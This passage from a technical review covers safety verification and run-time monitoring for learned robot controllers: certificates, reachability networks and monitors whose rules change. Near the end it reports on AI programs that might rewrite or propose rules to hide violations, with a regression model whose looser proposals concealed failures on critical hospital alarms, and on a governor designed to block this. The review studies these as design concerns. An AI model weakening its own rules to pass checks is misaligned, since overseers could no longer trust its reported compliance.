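The bounds depend on how the network splits a function between its two parts. For a start in [0.8, 1.2], writing the point's next position, 0.5x, as x minus 0.5x gives the loose bound [0.2, 0.8], while writing it as 0.5x minus zero gives the exact range, [0.4, 0.6]. A penalty on the bound's width during training favours splits that give tighter bounds.

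Fingerhut and colleagues varied this penalty's weight for a network that predicts the behaviour of a simulated tank system. An accuracy of 1 means perfect prediction, and a relative width of 1 means the bound is as tight as possible.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy (R²) | Relative width of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.9985 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.9852 | 1.00 |
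| 1 | 0.8646 | 1.00 |

The smallest penalty removed all the slack with almost no loss of accuracy. Larger penalties could shrink the bound only by making the function flatter, which reduced accuracy. These networks predict values and don't control anything, but larger penalties could also flatten a policy, making it react more weakly to the state. Engineers can detect when the slack is gone by comparing the verifier's bounds with sampled runs during training, and stop raising the penalty once the two nearly match.

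Shen and Chou made a similar comparison for policies and for learned models of a system's dynamics. They penalised the width of the reachable sets, starting with one-step predictions and gradually extending the horizon. On a simulated quadrotor and a task of pushing a T-shaped object, the bounds became much tighter, while prediction or tracking became only slightly less accurate.

Penalising the bounds of a learned dynamics model adds a risk because training the model, unlike training a policy, changes only the predictions and not what the robot does. If the penalty makes the model underestimate how quickly disturbances grow, the bounds will be tight but wrong. Shen and Chou ran sampled states through the true dynamics and found that the resulting states closely matched the predicted regions. Their formal guarantee covers only the learned model, and they suggest adding a measured allowance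 for its errors.

### Training a certificate that is easy to verify

Engineers can also train a certificate to suit the verifier. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a policy together with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and must fall at every step:

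V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state), where κ is a small positive constant.

If this holds wherever V is below some threshold ρ, and the system can't jump out of the region studied, every run that starts with V below ρ converges to the target. For the point on the line, V(x) = x² works because halving x divides V by four.

The training method divides the state space into boxes and computes the largest possible violation of the condition in each. It adjusts both networks to reduce these bounds and splits any box it can't yet verify. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The final verification took 144 seconds, or 49 seconds when the verifier started from the boxes left by training. An earlier method needed 1.1 hours to verify a region one-sixteenth the size.

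The condition applies only where V is below the threshold, so training could also satisfy it trivially by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave hardly any states to check. Shi and colleagues prevent this with a term that keeps the certified region large.

A verification that takes 49 seconds has to happen before deployment, but a run-time check can reuse its result for some new obstacles. Since V always falls, the system can't reach a state where V is higher than it is now. If the present state is in the certified region and V is higher everywhere on a new obstacle, the system won't be inside the obstacle at any step. The run-time check then needs only a lower bound on V over the obstacle. For example, if V(x) = x² and the point is at 1.0, V is 1. If positions above 1.5 become unsafe, V is at least 2.25 there, so the policy is safe. The test always fails for an obstacle that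 covers the target, where V is zero, and it may also fail for a harmless obstacle between the system and the target.

### Larger policies

Most of the trained policies in these experiments are small. The quadrotor policy of Chaudhury and colleagues has 96 hidden neurons, as do the policies of Wendl and colleagues. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), bounds become very loose as networks grow, which limits this kind of reachability analysis to controllers with hundreds of neurons. Generative motion planners, which propose whole paths for a robot, have millions of neurons.

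The same paper avoids verifying the planner directly. A small neural controller follows the planner's proposed paths, and the verifier checks only how closely the robot will follow them. Verification-aware training could then focus on this controller. When a new obstacle appeared, the verifier would check whether the obstacle touched the region around the proposed path that the robot might enter. If it did, the planner could propose another path.

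## Can the answers for new specifications be learned in advance?

When a robot is driving straight at a wall, a change in its braking deceleration requires almost no new computation. Its value function, p − v²/(2a), includes this deceleration as a, so the robot only has to insert the new value. In the earlier example, a wet floor that halved the deceleration would cut the margin from 1 metre to zero.

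Most systems have no such formula, but engineers can train a neural network to estimate the value from a state and a description of the constraint. Training can take hours, but it happens before deployment. When the constraint changes, the system evaluates the network with the new description, which takes milliseconds.

The answer concerns the best possible control, not the deployed policy, so engineers use it to filter the policy's actions one at a time. Suppose the point on the line can stand still, so its value with a wall at w is x − w. With the wall at 0.35, the policy's first action would move the point from 1.0 to 0.5, where the value is 0.15, so the filter allows it. The next would move it to 0.25, where the value is −0.1, so the filter blocks that action and holds the point at 0.5. If the wall were at 0.6, the filter would block the first action too.

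With the filter, the point never hits the wall, but under the policy alone it would. A positive value therefore doesn't show that the policy satisfies the new rule or can complete its task under it.

### Treating the constraint as part of the state

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses a few numbers to describe whatever may change, such as an obstacle's radius or the strength of the wind. It treats these numbers as extra state variables that stay constant, so one larger reachability problem covers every setting. Because each extra variable multiplies the size of a grid, the paper uses DeepReach, which trains a network directly on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and needs no solved examples. DeepReach samples states, times and parameters at random, and penalises the network for violating the equation or for giving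 the wrong margin at the end of the horizon.

In one simulation, a pursuer chases a vehicle of the same speed, and an engine failure cuts the vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. A controller that kept using the old value function continued towards its goal and collided. One that queried the network with the new turning rate began to evade at once and narrowly escaped. The value was negative when the engine failed, so no control could guarantee an escape from the worst possible pursuer. The vehicle survived because it delayed the collision until its engine recovered. Training the network took an hour and a quarter, about as long as training one for a single fixed turning rate.

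Other tests changed the specification itself. A simulated rocket landed on a drifting platform when the network was given the platform's current position, but missed when it was given the original position. The largest problem, with nine state variables and three parameters, involved three vehicles whose minimum separations could change. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same method to people's movements. Its parameters include the robot's confidence in its model of a person, and the region that the person might enter grows as this confidence falls.

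The equations treat the parameters as constant, so the value for a given platform position is calculated as if the platform will stay there. The rocket can therefore react when the platform moves but can't anticipate its next movement. Engineers also have to foresee which quantities may change and train the network over their whole range. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained network and ran all their tests in simulation.

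### Specifying a constraint with a picture

Some constraints are hard to describe with a few numbers. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of what the robot should avoid, such as objects lying in the wrong part of a table. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into vectors and predicts how the robot's actions will change them.

The unsafe set consists of all states whose vectors are similar enough to the vector of the user's image. Raw similarity worked poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues use labelled positions to train another network that brings out the features that matter. They then set the similarity threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method. It uses pairs of images that a person would consider equally unsafe to choose a threshold at which a set proportion of such pairs should count as similar. During training,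 any image in the recordings can serve as the constraint.

In simulation, the filter's own controller kept a car out of the forbidden region from 92.4% of 250 starting states that were truly safe. The rate was 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed region, so accepting arbitrary regions did not reduce the success rate in this test. It was 98.8% for a filter that received exact positions instead of images. The same network also worked with different thresholds. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it for forbidden distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

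AnySafe was also tested on a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table while a person steered it. In one comparison, the forbidden region lay between two regions that had their own separately trained filters. AnySafe classified the forbidden region as unsafe, but none of the separate filters did.

The conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not errors in the value function, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid the forbidden outcome. The method also assumes that the world model was trained on images like the user's, so it doesn't apply to a completely new kind of hazard.

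### A car near its limits

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a conditioned value function on a full-scale electric car. Besides the car's motion, the network receives the track boundaries for the next 254 metres, the friction between tyres and road, and the strength of possible disturbances. Only the boundaries are part of the specification, which requires the car to stay between them, while friction and disturbances are part of the dynamics.

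In simulation, Sahin and colleagues trained the network on 27 circuits and tested it on 11 others. A controller they had deliberately tuned badly left the track in every trial without the filter and in none with it. The filtered controller averaged 13.07 metres per second, compared with 13.16 when they trained a separate value function for each test track. The result held at all six friction levels they tried, from 0.4 to 2.0. Each level had only 30 trials, though, so a filter that failed one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of passing them all.

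The network needs an accurate friction value. When the true value was 0.92, an error of 0.1 did no harm, but an error of 0.2 in either direction led to violations in at least 40% of trials, and an error of 0.3 in about 90%. Even an underestimate can be dangerous, because the filter then makes corrections that don't suit a car with more grip.

On a closed test site, a professional driver tried to leave the track while the filter was running. The car's acceleration reached about 0.99 g, and its centre of gravity stayed between the track boundaries in every session. The specification ignores the car's width, so it allows a wheel to cross a boundary. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, so the result shows the filter's safety.

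When an autonomous racing controller drove instead, average lap times on an oval differed by only 3.1% between three versions of the network, including one that had not been trained on that track. The real car's acceleration differed from the model's prediction by up to 3.2 metres per second squared in some directions. Sahin and colleagues therefore present the network as an uncertified certificate and report only that the car stayed on the track in their tests.

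### Why not learn one obstacle at a time?

A track has two boundaries, but a warehouse may have any number of obstacles. Taking the smallest of the single-obstacle values can produce a large error, because the manoeuvres that avoid different obstacles may be incompatible.

Suppose a vehicle 60 centimetres wide is approaching two boxes too fast to stop, but can move up to 1 metre to either side before it reaches them. Each box is 2 metres wide, and the 20-centimetre gap between them is straight ahead. With only the left box there, the vehicle could move right and pass with 80 centimetres to spare. With only the right box there, it could move left and pass with the same clearance. The smaller of the two values is therefore 80 centimetres. But with both boxes there, the vehicle's best option is to aim for the gap, where it is 20 centimetres too wide on each side. The true value is −20 centimetres,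 and a collision is unavoidable.

The minimum is never below the true value, so all its errors are false-safe. A value function for one fixed policy wouldn't have this problem, but engineers would have to retrain it whenever they changed the policy.

A more accurate network would not eliminate the errors that come from taking the minimum of single-obstacle values. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, tested this minimum with exactly interpolated values. It still misclassified states in every setting with several obstacles, and 1.3% of runs in scenes with dead ends led to collisions.

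Learning about one obstacle at a time does help when obstacles move. Derajić describes the robot's position relative to the obstacle, so one learned function works for every encounter and doesn't have to be recomputed when the obstacle's predicted path changes. The robot still has to find one action that is safe with respect to all the obstacles around it.

A formal method can correctly combine answers computed for single obstacles if it repairs the combined result. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of constraints that might apply. Before deployment, the method calculates which actions are safe in each state of a grid for each constraint separately. At run time, the shield keeps only the actions that are safe under all the current constraints.

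No action remains in front of the two boxes, so the algorithm removes that state, then every earlier action that could lead to it, and repeats until each remaining state has at least one safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that this finds the most permissive safe controller for the combined constraints, within the limits of the grid. Their robot detects obstacles only within sensor range, so the shield treats everything beyond that range as unsafe. A newly discovered obstacle therefore can't make the actions allowed by the current shield unsafe.

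Every run in the navigation tests was safe. The repair took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The slowest repairs would miss the 0.4-second deadline in the braking example.

### Obstacles that can change at every query

Jang and Xiao train one network that takes all the nearby obstacles as input at once. Each obstacle is a disc with a position and a radius, and the arrangement can change from query to query.

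A value function normally depends even on distant obstacles, because the smallest margin in a nearly empty room may be the distance to a disc on the far side. Jang and Xiao cap the margin, so any distance above a constant δ counts as δ. The cap changes only positive margins, so it doesn't change which states are safe.

The simulated car moves at 0.6 units per second, the horizon is 1 second, and margins are capped at δ = 0.2. If a disc is 0.9 units away, the car can't get closer than 0.3 units to it within the horizon. The disc's margin stays at the cap, so the disc can't affect the value. Only discs within 0.8 units matter. In general, this radius is the top speed times the horizon, plus the cap.

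The network takes as input only the discs in this window, positioned relative to the car, so it can train on small scenes and work in much larger ones. It accepts at most six discs. If there are more, a preparation step merges pairs of discs by replacing each pair with the smallest disc that covers both. Merging enlarges the obstacles, so it can only make a correct value function more cautious.

#### How training favours caution

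DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation as an equality, and the remaining errors can make the value too high or too low. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be above the true value. They replace the equality with two requirements on the network's output W:

- Margin bound: W is never greater than the present margin.
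- No-fall condition: wherever W is at least zero, some control keeps W from falling as the remaining time runs down.

If W is nonnegative now, that control keeps it nonnegative. The margin is never below W, so it also stays nonnegative, and the system is safe for the whole horizon.

The braking robot shows how these requirements prevent false-safe errors. The robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. A cautious candidate based on a braking rate of 1.5 is W = p − v²/3. When the robot brakes fully, this W rises at a rate of v/3, so the candidate is acceptable. An optimistic candidate based on a rate of 3 is W = p − v²/6. This W falls at a rate of v/3 even under full braking, so it breaks the no-fall condition. At 2 metres per second and 0.8 metres from the wall, it would give a margin of 0.13 metres, although the robot needs a full metre to stop.

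Jang and Xiao build the margin bound into the network's last layer, which subtracts a non-negative amount from a smoothed margin. Training then maximises W while penalising violations of the no-fall condition. The region the network classifies as safe should therefore grow from the inside towards the true safe region.

The training program also searches for the arrangements of discs that violate the condition most and trains the network on them again. With at most six discs, 18 numbers describe an arrangement and one more gives the remaining time, so the search covers a bounded space instead of every possible scene. In tests on two million arrangements not used in training, the network violated the condition on 0.08% of them with this search and 0.22% without it.

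#### Speed and errors

| Method | Training before deployment | Preparation for each new scene |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | None | 53 to 248 ms |
| DeepReach, trained for each scene | None | 10 to 48 minutes |
| Jang and Xiao's network | 5.2 hours, once | 0.03 to 10 ms |

After this preparation, a query takes about a millisecond on one processor thread. The car has only three state variables, so even the grid solver would fit within the 0.4-second budget of the braking example. The network is more valuable for systems too large for a grid.

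Jang and Xiao tested the car in nine settings where no window held more than six discs. The network correctly classified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the truly safe states as safe. It classified no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid solution used for comparison, and no simulated run ended in a collision. Each of the six alternative methods classified unsafe states as safe or caused collisions in at least one setting, and the worst had collisions in 14.6% of runs in one setting.

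In three more crowded settings, merging discs reduced the share of safe states that the network recognised as safe to between 86% and 94%. In one cluttered scene, the network classified 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of them involved merged discs larger than any in training, so the cautious effect of merging no longer protected the car. A check on the range of the inputs would have flagged every one. In another setting, 2 of 48,000 runs ended in collisions because the steering derived from the network's output was wrong, although the network had correctly classified their starting states as safe.

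The quadrotor test had ten state variables, too many for a grid solution. Jang and Xiao therefore counted a state as safe if at least one of 1,027 sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle for one second. They compared their network with an updated version of Borquez's method and with DeepReach trained for each scene.

| Setting | Safe states recognised | Collisions | Collisions, updated Borquez method | Collisions, DeepReach for each scene |
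|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5% | 0.004% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3% | 0.16% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| Large room | 96.4% | 0.025% | 0.18% | 13.2% |

The comparison in the large room puts DeepReach at a disadvantage, because it had the same training budget as in rooms about a ninth of the size. In the setting with many obstacles, 59% of windows contained merged spheres larger than those in training, and the main effect was that the network classified fewer states as safe. Collisions were also more common close to obstacles, occurring in 0.3% to 0.5% of runs that started within half a metre of a sphere.

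### What guarantee is left?

Jang and Xiao claim no formal soundness. The margin bound holds by construction, apart from a small smoothing error, but the no-fall condition is only encouraged by training and was occasionally violated in tests. Their model also has no disturbances, and the obstacles stay still within the horizon. "Safe" means the vehicle can avoid a collision for one second, so a state may count as safe even if a collision just after that second is unavoidable.

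The method covers only avoid specifications. Whether a robot can reach a goal depends on obstacles and routes outside the network's window, so the network can't check reach-avoid specifications. It also can't represent a rule such as answering every request within two seconds.

Calibration can restore a statistical guarantee. Jang and Xiao use a method by Lin and Bansal that simulates 75,683 runs from states the network classifies as safe, then raises the threshold for "safe" until, with near certainty, no more than one in a thousand of the remaining states would lead to a failure. In the cluttered setting, Jang and Xiao's network still recognised 90% of safe states after this correction, while one competing method fell from 99% to 72%. The guarantee is an average over the sampled states and scenes, so the failure rate in an unusual arrangement could be higher, and the simulations take too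 long to repeat whenever an obstacle appears.

A filter can also recalibrate while it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts when the filter takes over, based on errors in its recent predictions. This limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run, but it doesn't rule out a serious error at any particular moment.

Formal verification would give a stronger guarantee, and Jang and Xiao plan to verify the no-fall condition. Because the network reads only a bounded window, one proof could cover scenes of any size. But the proof would be difficult. Shi and colleagues needed up to 29 million boxes for a system with six state variables, and dividing each of the 19 numbers here into just ten intervals would produce 10¹⁹ boxes. A run-time monitor could instead check the condition only near the current arrangement, as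 Henzinger and colleagues do for barrier certificates.

Engineers could also leave the network unverified and check only the control it recommends. The system would simulate that control for one second, record the sequence of actions, and compute its reachable set. If the set misses every obstacle, the system has a proven way to stay safe for that second, even if the network is wrong elsewhere. With Shen and Chou's tool for graphics processors, this check might be fast enough to use during operation.

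## How does a monitor take on new rules without losing track, and who may change them?

The learned value functions can't represent a rule with a deadline. To check one, a monitor has to follow events as they happen and store which requests are still unanswered. If the rule changes while a request is still unanswered, the monitor needs a way to carry this information over to the new rule.

### From a timed rule to an automaton

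A timed automaton is a set of states with conditions for moving between them, plus clocks that let a move depend on how much time has passed. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) uses a timed automaton to monitor a body sensor network, which tracks a patient's vital signs. In each cycle, a central hub requests data. The thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that.

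| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | No cycle is running | A cycle starts: open |
| Open | A cycle is running and no reply is outstanding | The hub requests data: waiting 1 |
| Waiting 1 | The thermometer has not replied | It replies: waiting 2. Time runs out or the cycle ends: error |
| Waiting 2 | The pulse sensor has not replied | It replies: open. Time runs out or the cycle ends: error |
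| Error | The system has broken the rule | Nothing |

Suppose a cycle starts at time 0, the hub requests data at 0.1 seconds and the thermometer replies at 0.6. The automaton is now in the state "waiting 2". At 1.0 seconds, the staff add a glucose sensor because the patient's condition has worsened. The new sensor must reply within two seconds of the pulse sensor.

The simplest response, deleting the monitor and starting one for the new rule, would miss a failure by either remaining sensor in the current cycle, because the new automaton would start in the closed state and stay there until the next cycle. Starting it in waiting 1 would also be wrong. The thermometer has already replied, so the monitor would wait for a second reply and then report a violation that never happened.

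Carwehl's group instead changes the automaton and keeps its current state. The group adds a state, waiting 3, between waiting 2 and open. If the pulse sensor replies at 1.2 seconds, the automaton moves to waiting 3, and the glucose sensor has until 3.2 seconds to reply.

### Changing the automaton during a run

Carwehl and colleagues describe five kinds of change, each with a rule for finding the new state from the old one.

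| Change | Effect on the automaton | New current state |
|---|---|---|
| Change a deadline | New time limits | The same |
| Replace an event | New event names on the moves | The same |
| Add a reply to the end of the chain | One more waiting state | The same |
| Remove a reply | One fewer waiting state | If the current state disappears, the next waiting state |
| Stop requiring a fixed order | One automaton for each reply | Open for replies already received, waiting for the others |

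The last change shows how the mapping works. If the old automaton is in the state "waiting 2", the thermometer has replied and the pulse sensor has not. The thermometer's new automaton therefore starts in "open", and the pulse sensor's starts in "waiting".

If the automaton changed while the monitor was processing an event, the monitor might apply part of the old rule and part of the new one. To prevent this, the program that manages the rules puts an adaptation event in the same queue as the sensor events. The monitor takes events from the queue in order, so it processes everything ahead of the adaptation event under the old rule and everything behind it under the new one.

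After the change, the monitor cancels the old timers, sets new ones and checks whether the automaton must change state immediately. If a deadline drops from three seconds to two when 2.5 seconds have already passed, the monitor reports a violation at once.

Carwehl's group tested the method on an Arduino Mega, a small circuit board with a 16-megahertz processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Processing an event took 0.13 milliseconds on average, so an adaptation event behind 100 others would wait about 13 milliseconds. Each monitor used between 355 and 1,136 bytes. Changing an automaton took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 milliseconds for deleting it and building a new one. Both times are short, so the main benefit of changing the automaton is that the monitor keeps its place in the current cycle.

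The monitors also correctly classified all 180 test traces, half of which contained violations, but the rules stayed fixed in this test. Carwehl and colleagues say they could not validate the verdicts under changing rules because they had no correct answers to compare them with. The catalogue is also limited because three of its five changes apply only to chains of replies.

### When is the stored state enough?

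*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) proposes a standard of correctness under which every verdict after a rule change should be the same as if the monitor had checked the new rule from the beginning of the run.

One example is a public registry that must notify users within 30 days of certain administrative actions. The monitor stores the date of the oldest action since the last notification. If the legal deadline drops to 15 days, the monitor can check the new rule using the same date.

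A monitor may be unable to apply a longer deadline to actions it has already marked overdue. Under a 15-day rule, it may discard the date once an action is overdue and store only the fact that it is overdue. If the deadline then changes to 30 days, the monitor can't determine whether 30 days have passed.

Some rule changes are impossible because the old rule never required the monitor to record information that the new rule needs. Suppose the registry replaces the 30-day rule with one that requires every notification to be followed by another within 30 days. With no administrative action to track, the old monitor is in the same state whether the registry sent a notification on day 0 and nothing has happened since, or nothing has happened at all. On day 31, only the first of these histories breaks the new rule.

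The way engineers write a rule can also affect which rules a monitor can switch to later. "P has happened or Q has happened" and "P or Q has happened" mean the same thing, but a monitor that stores a separate result for each part of a rule stores one result for P and one for Q under the first version, and a single combined result under the second. It can switch to the rule "P has happened" only if it was using the first version.

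The glucose sensor can also fail this standard. Suppose the pulse sensor had replied at 0.9 seconds, just before the change at 1.0. The automaton would be back in the open state, the same state it would be in if the hub had not yet requested data in this cycle. Under the new rule, a glucose reply would be due by 2.9 seconds in the first case but not in the second, and no mapping from the old state can distinguish the two cases.

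Hublet and colleagues prove that a computer can decide, for any two rules in the logics they study, which describe past events, whether the stored state is always enough. This can take an enormous amount of computation, because the problem is PSPACE-complete for rules without time limits and harder for rules with them. Engineers would therefore have to run this test before deployment on the changes they expect.

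If the stored state isn't enough, the monitor can replay a log of past events under the new rule. At 0.13 milliseconds per event, an hour of events arriving ten times a second would take about 4.7 seconds to replay. The log also has to contain the events the new rule covers. The monitor in the sensor network receives only the event types mentioned in its current rule, so it would have no record of glucose readings from before the change.

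### When the events themselves change

A software update can make a monitor lose track even if the rule stays the same. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (Bernabei and Pugliese, 2026) gives the example of a system that must encrypt every message before sending it. The old encryption component produced an event called "Encryptor", but its replacement produces one called "CryptoEngine". The system still encrypts every message, but the monitor no longer finds the event it requires.

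Bernabei and Pugliese look for matches by comparing the events immediately before and after each name. If "CryptoEngine" appears in the same places as "Encryptor" did, it is a candidate for the same role. They present this only as evidence of a possible match. For example, the method can't distinguish a step that runs three times in a row from one that runs five times. It could also confuse encryption with compression if the new component compressed messages at the same point, and a monitor that accepted this match automatically would let unencrypted messages through.

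A new rule may also mention something the system cannot detect. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, note that a robot that can recognise when its gripper is holding an object may need another perception module to recognise when it is dropping one. Their method, like AnySafe, uses similarity to reference images instead.

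### Who decides on a change?

In the body sensor network, a person decides which rule has changed and how. Carwehl and colleagues think fully automating this decision would be difficult and perhaps undesirable. A system that can rewrite its own rules can remove violations by weakening the rules. If hospital staff often respond to an alarm too late, for instance, a learning program could extend the deadline without making the responses any faster.

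Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, lets an AI program propose changes but gives it no authority to make them. A separate program, the governor, decides. The rules have the form "if a trigger occurs, a response must follow within a certain time, in at least a certain share of cases". Before deployment, the designers divide the trigger and the response into a protected part and an adaptable part:

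- The rule applies if the protected trigger or the adaptable trigger occurs.
- The response succeeds only if it satisfies both the protected part and the adaptable part.

A proposal may change only the adaptable parts, and only one at a time. It may also change the time limits and the required success rate within ranges the designers have set. As a result, no sequence of changes can exempt a protected trigger or drop the protected part of the response.

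If a proposal passes this structural test, the governor monitors the proposed rule alongside the current one. It counts as evidence only triggers that occur after it selects the proposal, because the AI program may have chosen the proposal to fit earlier data. The new rule takes effect only if the evidence shows a high enough success rate.

### How an overall success rate can hide a failure

Suppose a ward has 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are critical, and the rule requires a timely response to at least 90% of alarms. If the staff respond in time to all 9,900 routine alarms but to none of the critical ones, they satisfy the rule with a success rate of 99%.

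The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. If 20% of alarms are critical and every routine alarm gets a timely response, the overall rate of timely responses stays above 90% until the rate for critical alarms falls to 50%.

The governor therefore tests the success rate twice, once for all triggers and once for the protected ones. In each group it calculates a lower bound,

L = p − √(ln(π²q²/(6δ)) / (2q)),

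where q is the number of completed cases, p is their success rate and δ is the permitted probability of error. Both lower bounds must reach their thresholds.

The q² inside the logarithm lets the governor check a rule again after every new case. Without such a correction, each check gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck. In one of Lanotte's simulations, the rule's true success rate was 89.9%, just below the 90% threshold. An ordinary one-time test, when repeated, accepted the rule in 190 of 1,000 runs, while the bound above accepted it in none.

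Lanotte also simulated cases in which every response to a protected trigger failed and every other response succeeded. When protected triggers made up 1%, 3% or 5% of all triggers, a test of the overall rate accepted the proposed rule in all 200 runs at each level, while the double test never accepted it.

In a larger example, the AI program proposed extending the response window for hospital alarms from 3 time units to 8. The overall success rate under the new window was 95.3%, but the rate for critical alarms was only 60.8%. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, but the double test rejected it throughout.

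All of these data are synthetic, including the hospital alarms, and Lanotte chose the success rates for each group. The experiments therefore show that the double test blocks this kind of failure, but not how often it occurs in practice. The AI program was a small regression model that never received the success rate for protected triggers. It proposed bad rules because it was optimising the overall rate, not because anyone designed it to deceive the governor.

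The statistical guarantee covers only the cases that the governor used as evidence. If the ward loses half its staff the day after a new rule takes effect, the earlier success rate may no longer hold.

### Which rule applies to a request already in progress?

In Lanotte's design, each case stays under the rule in force when it began. If an alarm starts under an 8-unit window and the staff respond after 6, that response counts as a success, even if the window has since shrunk to 3. A response that misses the original window still counts as late if the window is extended after the alarm starts.

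In Carwehl and colleagues' approach, if the glucose sensor joins the network partway through a request, that request also needs a glucose reply. Under Lanotte's principle, the new requirement would begin with the next request.

Whoever changes a rule needs to specify whether it covers cases that have already begun, because the right choice depends on the change. Staff who responded within the time limit shouldn't be in violation because someone shortened the limit afterwards. But if doctors add a sensor because a patient is getting worse, they may want its reading immediately.

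### What if a change can't wait?

Lanotte's protection of rare triggers takes a long time. With a 90% threshold and a permitted error of 1.25%, the governor needs 928 protected cases without a failure. If only 1% of alarms are critical, collecting those cases will take about 92,800 alarms, or more than 15 months on a ward with 200 alarms a day.

A sharper statistical test could reduce the wait. In a simulation with a true success rate of 98%, an exact test needed a median of 240 cases, while Lanotte's bound needed 1,461. But the exact test assumes that the cases are independent and all have the same probability of success. Even 240 cases would be far too many for a drone whose airspace closes during a flight.

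Another difficulty is that Lanotte's governor tests whether the system already satisfies the proposed rule, so it can reject a stricter rule because the system is performing badly. If staff usually take 6 time units to respond, a 3-unit limit will fail the test, even if patients need the faster response. The design allows only one proposal for each version of the rule, so this failure could block later proposals.

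One possible compromise is to let stricter rules take effect immediately and require evidence or approval for looser ones. Any behaviour that satisfies a stricter rule also satisfies the rule it replaces, so tightening a rule by mistake may make the system less useful but doesn't permit anything that was previously forbidden. Lanotte's design doesn't make this distinction and treats both kinds of change alike.

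*STLSat* (2026), a program for checking rules in Signal Temporal Logic, can test whether a rule change is a tightening by searching for behaviour that satisfies the new rule but breaks the old one. The change is a tightening if no such behaviour exists. Shortening a response window passes this test, but limiting the rule to fewer triggers does not.

Many rule changes tighten some restrictions and loosen others, as when a no-fly zone moves with a convoy. Engineers can split such a change in two, closing the new area at once and reopening the old one only after approval. If approval is slow, closed airspace will build up behind the convoy.

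### Rules that contradict each other

The test for a tightening has a serious gap because it counts a contradictory rule as a tightening of every rule. No behaviour can satisfy a contradictory rule, so none can satisfy it while breaking the old rule. The governor therefore also has to check that some behaviour can satisfy the new rule together with all the others.

*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives an example from a railway system in which no behaviour can satisfy two timed rules about an angle at once. It warns that people can't find such conflicts by hand in a large set of rules. Software can miss them too. *STLSat* reports that an earlier method could skip the moments when a conflict arises. In the test for a tightening, the same error would only make the governor more cautious, because it would treat some stricter rules as looser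 ones.

Even a correct check of this kind can miss a conflict. Suppose one rule requires the thermometer to reply within two seconds of a request, and a new rule bars all sensors from transmitting for five seconds after a request. A run without any requests satisfies both rules, so the check finds no contradiction. But as soon as the hub requests data, the system will break one of them.

*Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) studies a stronger requirement that excludes such traps. Any run that has not yet broken a rule must have some continuation that satisfies all the rules. Here, the run just after the request has broken neither rule, but no continuation satisfies both, so the two rules do not meet the requirement.

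This test takes a lot of computation even for small sets of rules. The program from Jéron's group therefore starts with a few rules and searches for a run that leads to a trap. If it finds one, it checks whether the run also obeys the remaining rules. If the run breaks any of them, the program adds another rule to the set and searches again.

Comparing rules only in pairs takes less computation than checking them all together, but it can miss conflicts among three or more rules. For example, suppose a vehicle must turn left or right at a junction, must not turn left, and must not turn right. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

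These tests check only the rules, not the system's position or dynamics. "Stay out of this zone" is a consistent rule, but a drone already inside the zone can't obey it. The governor would need a reachability check from the drone's current state to detect this.

### Forged changes

If stricter rules take effect immediately, anyone who can send a convincing message can stop the system. A forged notice that closes all airspace would count as a stricter rule, and every drone that received it would have to land. An attacker could also send the rule against transmitting after a request, and every later request would then end in a violation.

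Lanotte's governor protects against bad proposals from the AI program, but not against messages forged to look like they come from the designers. The standard protections for software updates would help. A digital signature shows who issued a change, and a sequence number lets the monitor reject an old but genuine notice that an attacker sends again. Signatures don't help if the attacker has stolen the key or the real issuer makes a mistake.

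Designers can reduce the damage by limiting what each issuer may change. An airspace authority might be able to close zones but not alter the deadlines for a drone's sensors. Designers could also protect a minimum set of actions from any tightening, such as landing at one of several approved sites. This minimum would keep rules from becoming too strict, just as the protected core keeps them from becoming too loose. The drawback is that closing a landing site during an emergency there would then need slower approval.

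An attacker might instead block a genuine update that tightens the rules. The monitor would keep applying the old rules, because a blocked message looks the same as no message. To prevent this, the issuer could regularly send signed confirmations that the current rules still apply. If a confirmation failed to arrive, the system would switch to stricter rules chosen in advance, but an attacker who could jam the signal could then trigger that switch.

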